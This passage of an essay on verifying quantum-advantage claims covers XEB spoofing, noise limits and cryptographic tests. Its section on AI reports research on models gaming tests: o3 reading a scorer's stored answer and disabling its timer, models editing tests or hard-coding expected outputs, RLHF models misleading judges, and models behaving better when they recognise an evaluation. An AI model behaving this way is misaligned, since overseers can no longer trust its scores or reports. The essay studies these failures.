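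This makes the test computationally sound, but only if XQUATH holds, which is a very strong assumption. At 53 qubits, it rules out improving on the blind guess by even one part in nine quadrillion. Aaronson and Gunn listed whether it is true as an open problem.

XQUATH turned out to be false for shallow circuits. Aaronson and Gunn had considered an attack that adds up a few of the possible routes from the input to the output string, but found that each route contributes far too little. In *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (2022), Aharonov, Gao and colleagues instead followed simple patterns of correlation between qubits from layer to layer. Some of these patterns matter much more than others, and a single one is enough to refute XQUATH when the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of qubits. *Classically estimating observables of noiseless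 quantum circuits* (2024) extends the refutation to circuits with up to three quarters as many layers as qubits, if the gates connect neighbours in a brickwork pattern.

None of this produces a useful cheat. The advantage from a single pattern shrinks by a factor of 15 with each layer, so after 20 layers it gives a score of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, compared with Google's 0.002. According to *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), the best-known efficient spoofers were either impractical for real experiments or scored much lower than the experiments did. But the refutations removed the main theoretical reason for thinking that a good spoofer couldn't exist.

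### Cutting the circuit in two

Gao and colleagues' spoofer is the best-known practical attempt. The classical simulations of Google's 2019 experiment had all calculated, at great expense, what the circuit would do. Gao and colleagues went after the score instead. Their program works as follows:

1. Draw a line across the chip that divides the qubits into two halves, of about 27 each for Google's machine.
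2. Remove the effect of every two-qubit gate that crosses the line, either by leaving the gate out or by replacing it with complete noise.
3. Simulate each half separately. With 27 qubits there are only about 134 million combinations, which fit in the memory of one graphics processor.
4. Estimate the probability of a full string by multiplying the probabilities of its two halves.
5. Return the strings with the highest estimates, instead of sampling from them.

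The estimates in step 4 are poor but slightly better than chance, and step 5 exploits this by picking the strings with the highest estimated probabilities. A quantum computer can't do the same, because it outputs only samples, not their probabilities. The last step also takes little computation. Pairing the 10,000 likeliest strings from each half in every possible way gives 100 million different full strings.

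Gao and colleagues tested the program on simulated circuits modelled closely on three experiments by Google and China's USTC. The scores in the table are in millionths, so an ideal device would score about 1,000,000.

| Experiment | Circuit | Quantum computer's score | Spoofer's score | Spoofer's score as a share | Spoofer's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 qubits, 20 layers | 2,240 | 185 | 8% | 0.6 seconds |
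| USTC, 2021 | 56 qubits, 20 layers | 662 | 82 | 12% | 0.6 seconds |
| USTC, 2021 | 60 qubits, 24 layers | 366 | 8 | 2% | 1.5 seconds |

Gao and colleagues call these scores comparable to the experiments', which is generous. A judge who set the pass mark at the quantum computer's own score would have rejected all three, but one who required only a score clearly above 0 would have accepted them, given enough strings. Such a score was a large part of the original argument. A single desktop-class processor could also get within a factor of about ten of the experiments' scores in under a second.

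How the scores change with size is more worrying than the scores. If the number of layers and the error rate stay the same, adding qubits lowers a noisy quantum computer's score, because errors can occur in more places. The spoofer's score generally rises, because more of the qubits are far from the cut. For qubits arranged in a line and connected by fully random gates, Gao and colleagues find that the spoofer beats any machine with a fixed error rate once there are enough qubits. The spoofer's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. A bigger quantum computer therefore doesn't solve the problem unless its error rate is also lower.

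Such a badly damaged circuit scores so well partly because XEB and fidelity combine in different ways. If two separate quantum computers, each with a fidelity of 0.1 and an XEB score of 0.1, are treated as one machine, their fidelities multiply to give 0.01. Their combined score is 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21, which is roughly the sum of the two scores. Fidelity measures whether the whole state is right, whereas XEB also rises when only parts of it are right.

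The position of the errors also matters. In a real machine, they are scattered throughout the circuit. The spoofer does a similar amount of damage but puts all of it along one line, where it makes the simulation easy and lowers the score relatively little.

### The photonic machines

Spoofers did better against boson sampling, the task that photonic machines such as Jiuzhang and Borealis perform. Several photonic experiments also used a cross-entropy score as evidence, but Oh, Jiang and Fefferman (2022), in *Spoofing cross entropy measure in boson sampling*, knew of no theoretical evidence that a high score was hard for a classical computer to get. Boson sampling had no equivalent of the XQUATH conjecture to refute.

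Their program starts by generating many more candidate outcomes than it needs, using an easy method such as choosing uniformly at random, as they did in their main small example. It then gives each candidate a rough rating, for which they multiplied together the separate probabilities of each detector's reading. This rating ignores all correlations between detectors, but a classical computer can calculate it quickly, and outcomes with a high rating also tend to have a high ideal probability. The program keeps only the candidates with the highest ratings.

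Without the selection, the program scored much lower than the experiments. When it kept one candidate in ten, it scored much higher than they did over a wide range of photon numbers. These comparisons used medium-sized experiments, for which a classical computer can still calculate the score. Nobody could check the result at full size, but nobody could check the experiments' own scores there either. (The experimenters had likewise measured the score at medium size and inferred that the largest run was also good.)

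Oh and colleagues say that their program doesn't simulate the machines. It would probably fail other tests, such as a test of whether the samples fit the ideal distribution better than a named alternative. The weakness of that test is that the judge has to write down the alternative distribution, which is difficult to do for this program.

### When the score stops tracking the fidelity

Even without a cheat, XEB can give a badly wrong impression of a machine that is simply too noisy. Let ε be the chance of an error on each qubit in each layer, *n* the number of qubits and *d* the number of layers. Then ε*n* is the expected number of errors per layer. The fidelity falls as

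*F* ≈ exp(−ε*nd*)

at any noise level, until it reaches the tiny value that a random state would have. Ware, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *A sharp phase transition in linear cross-entropy benchmarking*, found that XEB follows the same formula only while ε*n* is below a critical value. Above that value it falls as

XEB ≈ exp(−*Cd*),

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the noise. The change is abrupt, like water freezing. If any qubit can interact with any other and the gates are fully random, both the critical value and *C* are about 0.92.

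For a circuit of this kind with 100 qubits and 20 layers, an error rate of 0.3% makes ε*n* 0.3, and fidelity and XEB are both about exp(−6), or 0.25%. An error rate of 2% makes ε*n* 2. The fidelity is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and XEB is about 10⁻⁸, so XEB overestimates the fidelity by a factor of more than two billion.

This happens because a single error almost anywhere ruins the state as a whole, but a correlation that involves only a few qubits survives errors elsewhere on the chip. The state as a whole accounts for most of the score when noise is low, but when noise is high, the remaining score comes from these local correlations, which contribute almost nothing to fidelity. They are also easy to reproduce classically, and a spoofer that simulates each half of a chip separately produces them with almost no extra computation.

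The critical value depends on the chip's layout and its gates. Ware and colleagues put the maximum at about 1.1 errors per layer when all qubits can interact, and about 0.69 when they sit in a line. In *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling*, Morvan, Villalonga and colleagues (2023) calculated that the critical value is at least 0.47 for the grids that Google uses. This Google-led team also saw the transition in the laboratory by adding noise to small circuits whose fidelity they could calculate.

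Their 67-qubit experiment had a fidelity of roughly 0.1% after 32 layers, or about 0.2 errors per layer, which is well below the limit. The 70-qubit experiment was also well below it. Dominik Hangleiter, on Quantum Frontiers, places Google's 2019 experiment "just at the boundary" and says USTC's machines had comparable noise and Quantinuum's were much better. He may be judging the 2019 experiment a little harshly. Its fidelity of 0.2% after 20 layers is about 0.3 errors per layer, which is closer to the limit than the later experiments but still below it.

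So in these experiments XEB probably tracked fidelity fairly well, provided the errors were local and largely independent of one another, as the theory assumes. The teams put a lot of work into checking this on their own hardware, but a judge who receives only strings from an untrusted server can't check it.

Staying below the critical value also doesn't rule out cheating. Morvan and colleagues show this with a simple model in which two halves of a chip share one gate every few layers. XEB tracks fidelity if the machine keeps more than 1/16 of its fidelity from one shared gate to the next. But a classical program that leaves out the shared gates outscores the machine unless the machine keeps more than 1/4. If a machine keeps 1/8, XEB tracks its fidelity, but the program still outscores it. Laboratory work could therefore show that XEB measures this machine's fidelity extremely well without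 showing whether a classical program can outscore it.

Morvan and colleagues argue that their large experiments also clear the higher bar. They estimate that the local correlations fade so quickly with each layer that a spoofer would score far below their 70-qubit machine at 24 layers. This estimate of their own machine's advantage comes from simulations with a simplified set of gates and covers the kinds of spoofer they considered. It is a good reason to think that the known spoofing methods don't work at that size.

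### Could there be a better test?

Researchers have looked for scores that are harder to fake, with mixed results. One successor to XEB, the system linear cross-entropy score, applies to more structured circuits that can simulate physical systems, and it has its own version of the XQUATH assumption. Tanggara, Gu and Bharti (2024), in *Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking for Sublinear-Depth Circuit*, refuted that assumption for shallow circuits of the simplest type and showed that a classical program can spoof the score if the quantum machine is noisy enough.

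Bentsen, Fefferman and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Sample-efficient benchmarking of shallow all-to-all random quantum circuits*. They found that a nonlinear version of the cross-entropy clearly separates noisy quantum computers from the best current spoofers in shallow circuits where any qubit can interact with any other. But people designed those spoofers to beat the old score, and no one has yet tested the new score against programs written to beat it.

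Any test of this kind may also have a limit. In *A game of quantum advantage*, Stilck França and Garcia-Patron imagine a contest between Bob, who owns a quantum computer, and Alice, who doubts him. Alice proposes a classical distribution that she says matches Bob's output, and Bob must answer with a test that tells the two apart. Alice can then propose a new distribution, and they continue until one of them runs out of ideas.

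Every test that distinguishes Bob's strings from Alice's also helps Alice. If he shows that his strings contain an even number of 1s 60% of the time and hers only 50%, she can adjust hers to match. Stilck França and Garcia-Patron prove that if Bob could always find a test that runs efficiently on a classical computer, Alice could use his tests to build an efficient simulation of his machine. There would then be no quantum advantage to demonstrate, so Bob can't win with efficient tests for random circuits.

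This theorem supports Aaronson and Hagar's shared view that checking these samples is about as hard as faking them. Even a much more modest test seems infeasible. According to Stilck França and Garcia-Patron, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the output of a random quantum circuit from a series of coin tosses. Such a method would also give an efficient way to produce unusually likely strings, which is what a spoofer needs.

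The theorem is about random circuits that Alice and Bob know equally well. It doesn't rule out a test in which the judge builds the circuit around a secret.

### The same failure in AI

Researchers built every spoofer described so far to expose a weak test. An AI model can learn to spoof a test without anyone intending it, because developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, and this can reward any shortcut that passes.

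METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR tested OpenAI's o3 model on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that a program scores automatically. One problem was to write code that does a calculation on a graphics processor as fast as possible. The scoring program worked out the correct answer in advance to check the result. o3's code found the stored answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that the timer relied on, so the scoring program couldn't measure how long the code had taken.

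METR found cheating of this general kind in 39 of o3's 128 attempts at RE-Bench (about 30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that o3 could read the entire scoring program in RE-Bench but usually not in HCAST. METR caught the cheating because it could see what o3 had done. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that o3 was remarkably good at writing fast code.

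RE-Bench and XEB failed for the same reason. A proxy validated on systems that attempt the intended task can fail on systems optimised for the score. XEB matches fidelity when a machine runs the circuit and its only errors come from noise. Automatic tests measure programming skill reasonably well among people who try to write working programs and sometimes make mistakes. In both cases, the link between score and ability depends on how the score was produced.

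Certifying an ability is harder for AI in one respect. Hangleiter's trusted experimenter can vouch for a quantum computer because the hardware doesn't look for loopholes in XEB. An honest AI developer can run a test exactly as described and still be wrong about the model's ability, if the model found a loophole that the developer didn't know about.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) measured how often models pass tests by cheating. The researchers took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version, made from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test cases and returned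 the expected values.

The 76% doesn't mean that three quarters of GPT-5's ordinary passes were false, because normal tasks have an honest solution and a model that can find it is less likely to cheat. The risk of a false pass is greatest on tasks beyond the model's ability, which are the tasks a judge would use to look for superhuman performance.

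## How far can one reason from cases that can be checked to cases that cannot?

Similarly, nobody can compute the XEB score of the strings from the largest random-circuit experiments, so the teams estimate it from other circuits that a classical computer can still simulate. This assumes that the experimenter can be trusted and that a machine's performance on the circuits people can check is evidence of its performance on the ones they can't.

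### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

In 2019, Google could compute exact scores for its 53-qubit circuits only up to 10 layers, as Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung (2021) note in *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits*. The circuits behind its quantum advantage claim had 20 layers. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021) describes two ways Google estimated the scores it could not compute.

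The first estimate started from the error rates of the individual parts. If errors are independent, the fidelity is roughly the chance that nothing goes wrong, which the team could calculate by multiplying the success rates of every gate and measurement. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann, 2025) gives Google's average error rates as 0.16% for one-qubit gates, 0.62% for two-qubit gates and 3.8% for measurements. A 53-qubit circuit with 14 layers has 795 one-qubit gates, 301 two-qubit gates and 53 measurements. The chance of no error is about 28% across the one-qubit gates, 15% across the two-qubit gates and 13% across the measurements. Multiplying these gives a fidelity of about 0.55%.

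The second way was to run simplified circuits on the same chip. A patch circuit leaves out every two-qubit gate that crosses a line through the chip, so a classical computer can simulate the two halves separately. An elided circuit leaves out only some of those gates, all in the early layers, so it is harder to simulate but closer to the full circuit. Spoofers also cut the circuit along a line, but here the quantum computer runs the simplified circuit and the classical computer only grades the output.

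The teams tested this method where they could still compute the full score. In *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021), USTC compared the three types of circuit at 10 layers, from 15 to 56 qubits. On average, patch circuits scored 1.05 times as high as full circuits and elided circuits 1.10 times as high, so the simplified circuits gave a close but slightly high estimate of the full circuits' score.

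Quantinuum ran its circuit forwards and then in reverse. A perfect machine would return to its starting state, so the team only had to count how often that happened. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, a machine that returns 4% of the time has a one-way fidelity of about 20%. But some errors can cancel out on the way back. For example, a gate that always turns a qubit slightly too far may, when reversed, turn it too far by the same amount in the opposite direction.

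Some recent teams extrapolate less. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) estimates fidelity from two substitute measurements made at the same number of layers as the hard circuit. This avoids guessing how the machine behaves in deeper circuits, but neither measurement gives the hard circuit's fidelity directly.

### Does agreement between the estimates count?

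Dominik Hangleiter defends these estimates on Quantum Frontiers by arguing that they start from different places and arrive at the same answer. For the agreement to be a coincidence, the machine's behaviour would have to change just where the circuits become too hard to check, and in a way that misled every method equally. He adds that physicists accepted the Higgs boson and gravitational waves on similar evidence, which depended on detector models, data selection and extrapolation.

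I think that comparison describes the methods fairly but overstates their independence. Two detectors run by different teams found the Higgs boson, whereas Google's 2019 estimates all came from one chip. If an error appeared only when all 53 qubits had interacted over many layers, tests of patches and of individual gates could all miss it. IBM makes a similar objection in *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, which also promotes an alternative.

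*Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) checked Google's 2019 experiment by computing the exact probabilities of three million of its strings. The calculation took 107,520 processors 8.5 days. The score was 0.191%, give or take 0.058 percentage points, against Google's estimate of 0.224%. The margin is too wide to rule out that Google's estimate was a third too high, but a score of zero would have been very unlikely.

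This is good evidence for the method, because Google had published the strings long before anyone could compute their probabilities. Such checks are rare because they are so hard to do. Liu and colleagues estimate that their calculation was more than a thousand times harder than imitating Sycamore's noisy output. Imitating it takes only about two good strings in every thousand, while checking it takes the exact probability of every string.

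Even when the score is correct, inferring fidelity from it takes some trust, because fidelity describes the state a machine prepared, while the strings show only how that state responds to one kind of measurement. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), Hangleiter points out that for a typical random circuit there is a state with a fidelity of about 79% whose strings are just coin tosses. Someone could hand over coin tosses and say they came from that state. He therefore defines the task as preparing a state that would do equally well under other measurements. Most of the experiments tried only one kind of measurement, so concluding that they achieved this is also an extrapolation. It is a modest one, because changing the measurement takes only one-qubit gates, which have low error rates.

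### The objections to Google's data

Gil Kalai, a mathematician and long-standing sceptic about quantum computers, thinks Google's predictions were suspiciously accurate. The formula that multiplies the success rates gave predictions within 10–15% of the measured scores. Google told him this was to be expected because it knew each error rate to within about 20%. If its estimates were wrong independently, and as often too high as too low, the mistakes would mostly cancel. For the 14-layer circuit above, Google's calculation gives an expected deviation of about 8.6%.

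The argument depends heavily on that cancellation. If every estimated error rate were 20% too low, the predicted fidelity would be too high by a factor of about 2.8.

Kalai and colleagues looked for signs that the assumptions fail. Google had published two sets of measurement errors that do not match. For one qubit, the chance of reading a 1 as a 0 is 2.8% in the first set and 8.5% in the second. Google had not released the error rates of individual two-qubit gates, so Kalai and colleagues read them off a figure in its paper. They could not reproduce the published predictions with those values.

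The patch circuit results also look odd. In a 22-qubit test discussed in *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), a simplified version of the formula predicts a score of 0.37 for each half, but the halves scored 0.38 and 0.46. At 53 qubits, some halves missed their predictions by 40–50%, yet the product of the two halves' scores was usually within about 10% of its prediction. Kalai and colleagues suspect that Google's calibration adjusted the machine as a whole towards the expected results. They say that even Google's claims about 10 to 20 qubits "cannot be considered conclusive".

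They also object to the extrapolation itself, because a machine may get worse with size faster than anyone expects. USTC's 83-qubit experiment gives some support to the worry about prediction. Google's type of formula overestimated its scores by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.7. USTC added errors from idle qubits and from imperfect starting states, and the refined formula then worked well at 31 qubits. At 83 qubits it predicted only 50–70% of the reported score. The machine did better than predicted, which is the less worrying direction, but a formula that fits at 31 qubits clearly need not fit at 83. (Kalai and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from using an average error for the idle qubits.)

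The complaint about missing and inconsistent data seems justified to me. It casts much less doubt on the 2019 score, because the exact calculation needed only the circuit and the strings, not the formula or the published error rates. No such calculation exists for the newer and larger experiments.

### Circuits that reveal their own errors

Another approach is to build the check into the circuit, for example by designing it so that, at some point, a certain group of qubits must contain an even number of 1s. An odd number then reveals an error, and nobody has to simulate the rest of the computation. This check relies on what physicists call a symmetry, an operation that leaves the correct state unchanged.

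One of Hangleiter's examples uses two copies of the same circuit. Swapping the copies should make no difference, and measuring their qubits in matching pairs tests this while also producing strings that are hard to simulate. This method takes roughly twice as many qubits. It also requires trust in the source of the strings, since anyone can easily make up strings that pass.

IBM and the University of Chicago announced the largest experiment of this type on 30 July 2026. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. They started with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, a family that classical computers can simulate easily, and then added T gates, which make simulation hard. The certificate works like this:

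1. Extra qubits check the Clifford circuit for errors while it runs. The team throws away every run in which a check fails, and keeps about one in 2,600.
2. The team measures the fidelity of the surviving Clifford runs directly, which is feasible because the correct state is known. It was about 38%.
3. The team adds T gates only in places where they don't affect the checks. The checks then catch the same errors as before.
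4. Some errors do no harm in the Clifford circuit but might do harm once the T gates are there. The team estimates how common these are and subtracts them.

If *F*₁ is the fidelity of the Clifford circuit and *F*₂ that of the hard circuit, the result is

*F*₂ ≥ *F*₁ − (share of surviving runs with a harmless error).

The share was about 1%. After allowing for statistical uncertainty in both numbers, the team was 95% confident that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 34.9%. Google's 2019 experiment had a fidelity of about 0.2%.

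That figure comes from a revised experiment, because the first one ran into trouble within weeks.

| | Original circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits in the computation | 70, in a chain | 64, in a ring |
| Qubits including checks | 97 | 76 |
| Layers | 70 | 73 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Certified fidelity | at least 28.4% | at least 34.9% |
| Strings kept | 2,051 in 16.1 minutes | 1,389 in 14.5 minutes |
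| Reported classical simulation | 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs | none |

When IBM (2026) announced the original result, its director of research said "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) reported in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* that they had simulated the experiment. A simulator normally follows all the qubits through time, which here could take a table of 2⁷⁰ numbers. They instead worked along the chain of qubits from one end to the other, which took a table of only 2³⁵. They projected that merely matching the certified fidelity would take 10.6 minutes, less than the quantum computer needed. The revised circuit is a ring, so it has no end to start from, and they estimate that their method is impractical for it.

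The simulation weakened the claim about classical computers but supported the certificate. The exact probabilities gave a fidelity of about 35% (95% interval 30% to 40%), consistent with the certified minimum of 28.4%. Manabe and colleagues later joined the revised paper as co-authors, but their calculation used the published strings, so anyone with enough GPUs can repeat it.

The certificate still depends on assumptions about the noise. Errors must be random flips of certain kinds, and the team randomises the gates to make this more likely. The noise must also affect the Clifford and hard circuits in the same way, and the T gates must add no noise of their own. The last assumption is plausible because the hardware performs a T gate by adjusting the timing of later pulses. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that no check would detect one type of error on the T gates, but they consider that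 error unrealistic. The bound held when they tested it with 5 and 75 T gates, where they could still measure or estimate the fidelity by other means.

These assumptions are weaker than the ones behind XEB, but they certify the run only for someone who believes the laboratory's account of it. Someone who received only the strings would learn nothing from the certificate.

### A number that another machine can check

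Running a random circuit again doesn't check the first run, because the second run returns a different string. Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, described in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), produces a number instead, so the results of two runs can be compared.

The team runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit and runs the circuit in reverse. It then acts on a second, distant qubit, repeats the whole sequence and measures the second qubit. The average over many runs of the experiment shows how far the disturbance has spread. If it hasn't reached the second qubit, the average is exactly 1. Once it has, the average depends on the particular circuit.

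Any good enough quantum computer should get the same number for the same circuit, within its margin of error. According to PostQuantum's *Google Announces “Verifiable Quantum Advantage” on Willow Quantum Chip* (2025), the hardest circuits used 65 qubits, and Google estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 3.2 years for each data point, about 13,000 times as long as the quantum computer took.

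A number is a useful test only if it is hard to guess. If nearly all large circuits gave the same value, a cheat could return the average without running the circuit. In *Towards verifiable quantum advantage with random circuits*, Mele, Mele and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with Google, prove that for many kinds of random circuit, the differences between circuits' values shrink only slowly as the number of qubits grows, so a quantum computer can still measure them. They leave open whether the values are hard for classical computers to calculate, and their proof led them to a faster classical method for the simplest version of the task.

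On Quantum Frontiers, Hangleiter calls the experiment "hopefully-in-the-future-verifiable", which seems right. Checking it requires a second machine that people have reason to trust. The check would be more convincing if that machine used different hardware, since two similar chips might make the same mistake.

### Hiding the answers from the judge

AI evaluators can also practise on cases where they know the answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment, now called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than the judges but less capable than a group of experts. The judges try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help. Evaluators then check those answers against the experts' answers.

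In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants answered difficult exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. They could chat with a model that was often wrong. They did better with its help than either they or the model did alone, so people can get some use out of an assistant they can't fully check.

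Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) got a much less reassuring result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. It made the models no better at the tasks but better at convincing the judges, who had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 for programming problems.

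A judge's accuracy with one model may not carry over to the next, even on the same questions. The patch circuits did not raise this problem, because quantum chips are not trained to win a judge's approval.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had stronger and weaker models play four games in which the weaker one tries to catch or resist the stronger one. They rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the weaker player scores about one point in eleven. They then calculated how well oversight would work across a 400-point gap if trusted models could supervise slightly stronger ones in a chain.

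| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate, in which models argue before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game with a misleading adviser | 9.4% |

I think the differences between the games matter more than the exact figures. A judge who had tested oversight only with debates would be far too optimistic about finding backdoors. The curves also flatten at both ends, where a model is too weak to play or is already as good as the game allows. Measurements from the steep middle don't show where the upper limit is.

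Another problem with using sandwiching to predict oversight of superhuman systems is that somebody in the experiment has to know the right answer. Experimenters usually make the judges weaker by withholding a text, time or training, and a judge given the text would understand the right answer. A superhuman system might give an answer that no human would understand even after a year of study, so no sandwiching experiment could include it.

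### Waiting for the answer

The closest AI counterpart to the echo experiment is to record an answer now and check it when a better method arrives. People have done this in chess for decades, since players write down their moves. *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used the program Crafty to estimate how much worse each champion's moves were than the program's own choices. José Raúl Capablanca came out best. Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions it was grading. Anyone can now grade the same games with engines far stronger than any human.

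A weak grader can still be useful if its mistakes are random, because they average out over thousands of moves, as Google hoped its errors would. Mistakes that favour one style don't average out. Capablanca liked simple positions, where errors are easier to avoid, so Guid and Bratko also had to allow for how difficult the positions were.

Later checks can also overturn expert beliefs. For more than a century, chess books treated two bishops against a knight as generally a draw. In the 1980s Ken Thompson computed every possible position with those pieces and found that the bishops usually win, though it can take more than 50 moves. In 1970, any grandmaster who followed the books would have wrongly judged it a mistake for a program to play for the win.

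Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. Karger and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* from questions about future events, so no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Suppose a system gets 85% of yes-or-no forecasts right and the best humans get 80%. If each answers a separate set of independent questions, they need about 460 each before the difference is twice its standard error. Checking that many forecasts is manageable for next month's events, but hardly for events 20 years away.

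The delay also means that the developer may have replaced the system several times before the answers are in, and the record will be for the old one. A later AI that learned from the earlier one's answers is also a poor checker, for the same reason as a second quantum chip of the same design.

### What justifies the step to harder cases

Quantum teams can extrapolate because they have a theory of how their machines fail. It predicts how fast fidelity should fall as they add qubits and layers, and it gives a noise level above which XEB stops being reliable. The teams can measure the noise in single gates, in gates that run together and in whole circuits, and compare each with the theory. The exact check of Google's strings was a test that the theory could have failed. The theory is far from perfect, as the 83-qubit results show, but people know roughly what would make it fail.

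AI evaluators cannot predict whether a model will find a correct cure for a disease by multiplying together its error rates on small steps. They have trends instead, such as the curves for the oversight games, and a trend can continue for years without anyone knowing why or when it will stop. I'd trust a trend to hold for slightly harder questions of the same kind, but not for questions that no human can answer.

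Models can also distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, against 92% for a human comparison group. That study measured only recognition, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025) found that recognition also affects behaviour. The models in that study took fewer forbidden hidden actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't.

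If a judge checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, she can normally be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for the pool she drew from. If she can check only some kinds of question, and the system can tell which kinds, its record on those is weak evidence about the rest. A noisy qubit doesn't behave better just because it is in a patch circuit, a simplified circuit whose output can be checked, but an AI could behave better on questions it knows can be checked. The judge therefore has to make the questions she can check look just like the ones she can't.

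## Can a secret planted in the test expose a cheat?

Patch circuits and IBM's certificate don't help a customer who rents a quantum computer over the internet, because the owner could have made up the strings on a laptop.

The customer's one advantage as the verifier is that she writes the questions. She can build a question around a trapdoor, secret information that makes the problem easy for her but leaves it hard for everyone else. She can then check an answer that she couldn't have worked out without the secret.

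### A test that only a quantum computer can pass

*A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) presents such a test, which an ordinary computer can give to a single untrusted machine. It uses two functions, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that anyone can compute. Each output *y* comes from exactly one input *x*₀ to *f*₀ and exactly one input *x*₁ to *f*₁. Finding two inputs that share an output is easy with the trapdoor but infeasible without it.

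Lecture notes by Poremba (2025), *Quantum Advantage & Cryptographic Tests of Quantumness*, give a simplified version of the protocol:

1. The verifier creates the two functions, sends them to the prover and keeps the trapdoor.
2. The prover sends back an output *y*. From now on its answers have to concern the two inputs that lead to this *y*.
3. The verifier tosses a coin to choose between two questions.
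4. If she asks for an input, the prover must send one that produces *y* under either function.
5. If she asks for an equation, the prover must send a string *d* (not all 0s) and a single bit *c* that correctly relate the two inputs.

The string *d* picks out some positions, and the right *c* is 0 if *x*₀ and *x*₁ differ in an even number of them and 1 if they differ in an odd number. For example, 011 and 110 differ in the first and third positions. If *d* is 100, it picks out only the first position, so the right *c* is 1. If *d* is 101, it picks out both, so the right *c* is 0. The verifier uses the trapdoor to compute both inputs from *y* and checks the answer.

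A quantum prover starts with an equal mix of all the inputs to both functions, computes the outputs and measures only the output. This gives a random *y* and leaves the remaining qubits in an equal mix of (0, *x*₀) and (1, *x*₁), where the first bit shows which function the input belongs to. To answer the input question, the prover measures these qubits and gets one of the two inputs.

To answer the equation question, it first applies to every qubit the gate that turns a 0 into an equal mix of 0 and 1. The amplitude of each possible result (*c*, *d*) is then proportional to

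(−1)^(*d*·*x*₀) + (−1)^(*c* + *d*·*x*₁),

where *d*·*x* is the number of positions in which both strings have a 1. If the equation is right, the two terms have the same sign and add up. If it is wrong, they cancel, so a perfect machine never returns a wrong equation. It passes without ever learning both inputs, and whichever measurement it makes destroys the mix it would need for the other question.

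An ordinary program doesn't have that limitation. Someone could save a copy of its memory just after it sends *y*, ask for an input, then restore the copy and ask for an equation. This is called rewinding. If the program were good at both questions, rewinding would produce one input and a correct equation, which together reveal one bit of information about the other input. Brakerski and colleagues proved that no efficient program can get both right noticeably more than half the time, provided a problem called learning with errors is hard.

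Suppose a cheating program answers the input question correctly with probability *p* and the equation question with probability *q*. Rewinding it would give two right answers with probability at least *p* + *q* − 1. Since that can't exceed 1/2, the average of *p* and *q* can't exceed 3/4. Nobody has to do the rewinding, because the proof only needs it to be possible. A cheat can reach 75% by choosing an input, computing *y* from it and guessing the equation. Its chance of passing 48 rounds in a row is about one in a million. (A real quantum computer makes mistakes too, so in practice the verifier would accept any machine that scores reliably above 75%.)

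Brakerski and colleagues had to prove that a cheat who has one input cannot work out even a single bit about the other, whichever positions the cheat chooses. Assuming that nobody can find both inputs would not have been enough, because a cheat who cannot work out the second input might still know one convenient equation about the two.

Learning with errors is the problem of recovering a list of secret numbers from many linear equations whose results are slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, this would be a school exercise. The small errors spoil the usual method, and the best known attacks, classical or quantum, take exponentially long. The test's soundness is therefore computational, but it rests on a problem that cryptographers have been attacking since 2005. (AI systems may turn out to be better codebreakers than cryptographers.)

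If the assumption holds, a machine that passes can do something no classical computer can, but its answers to other questions could still be wrong.

### Checking any quantum computation

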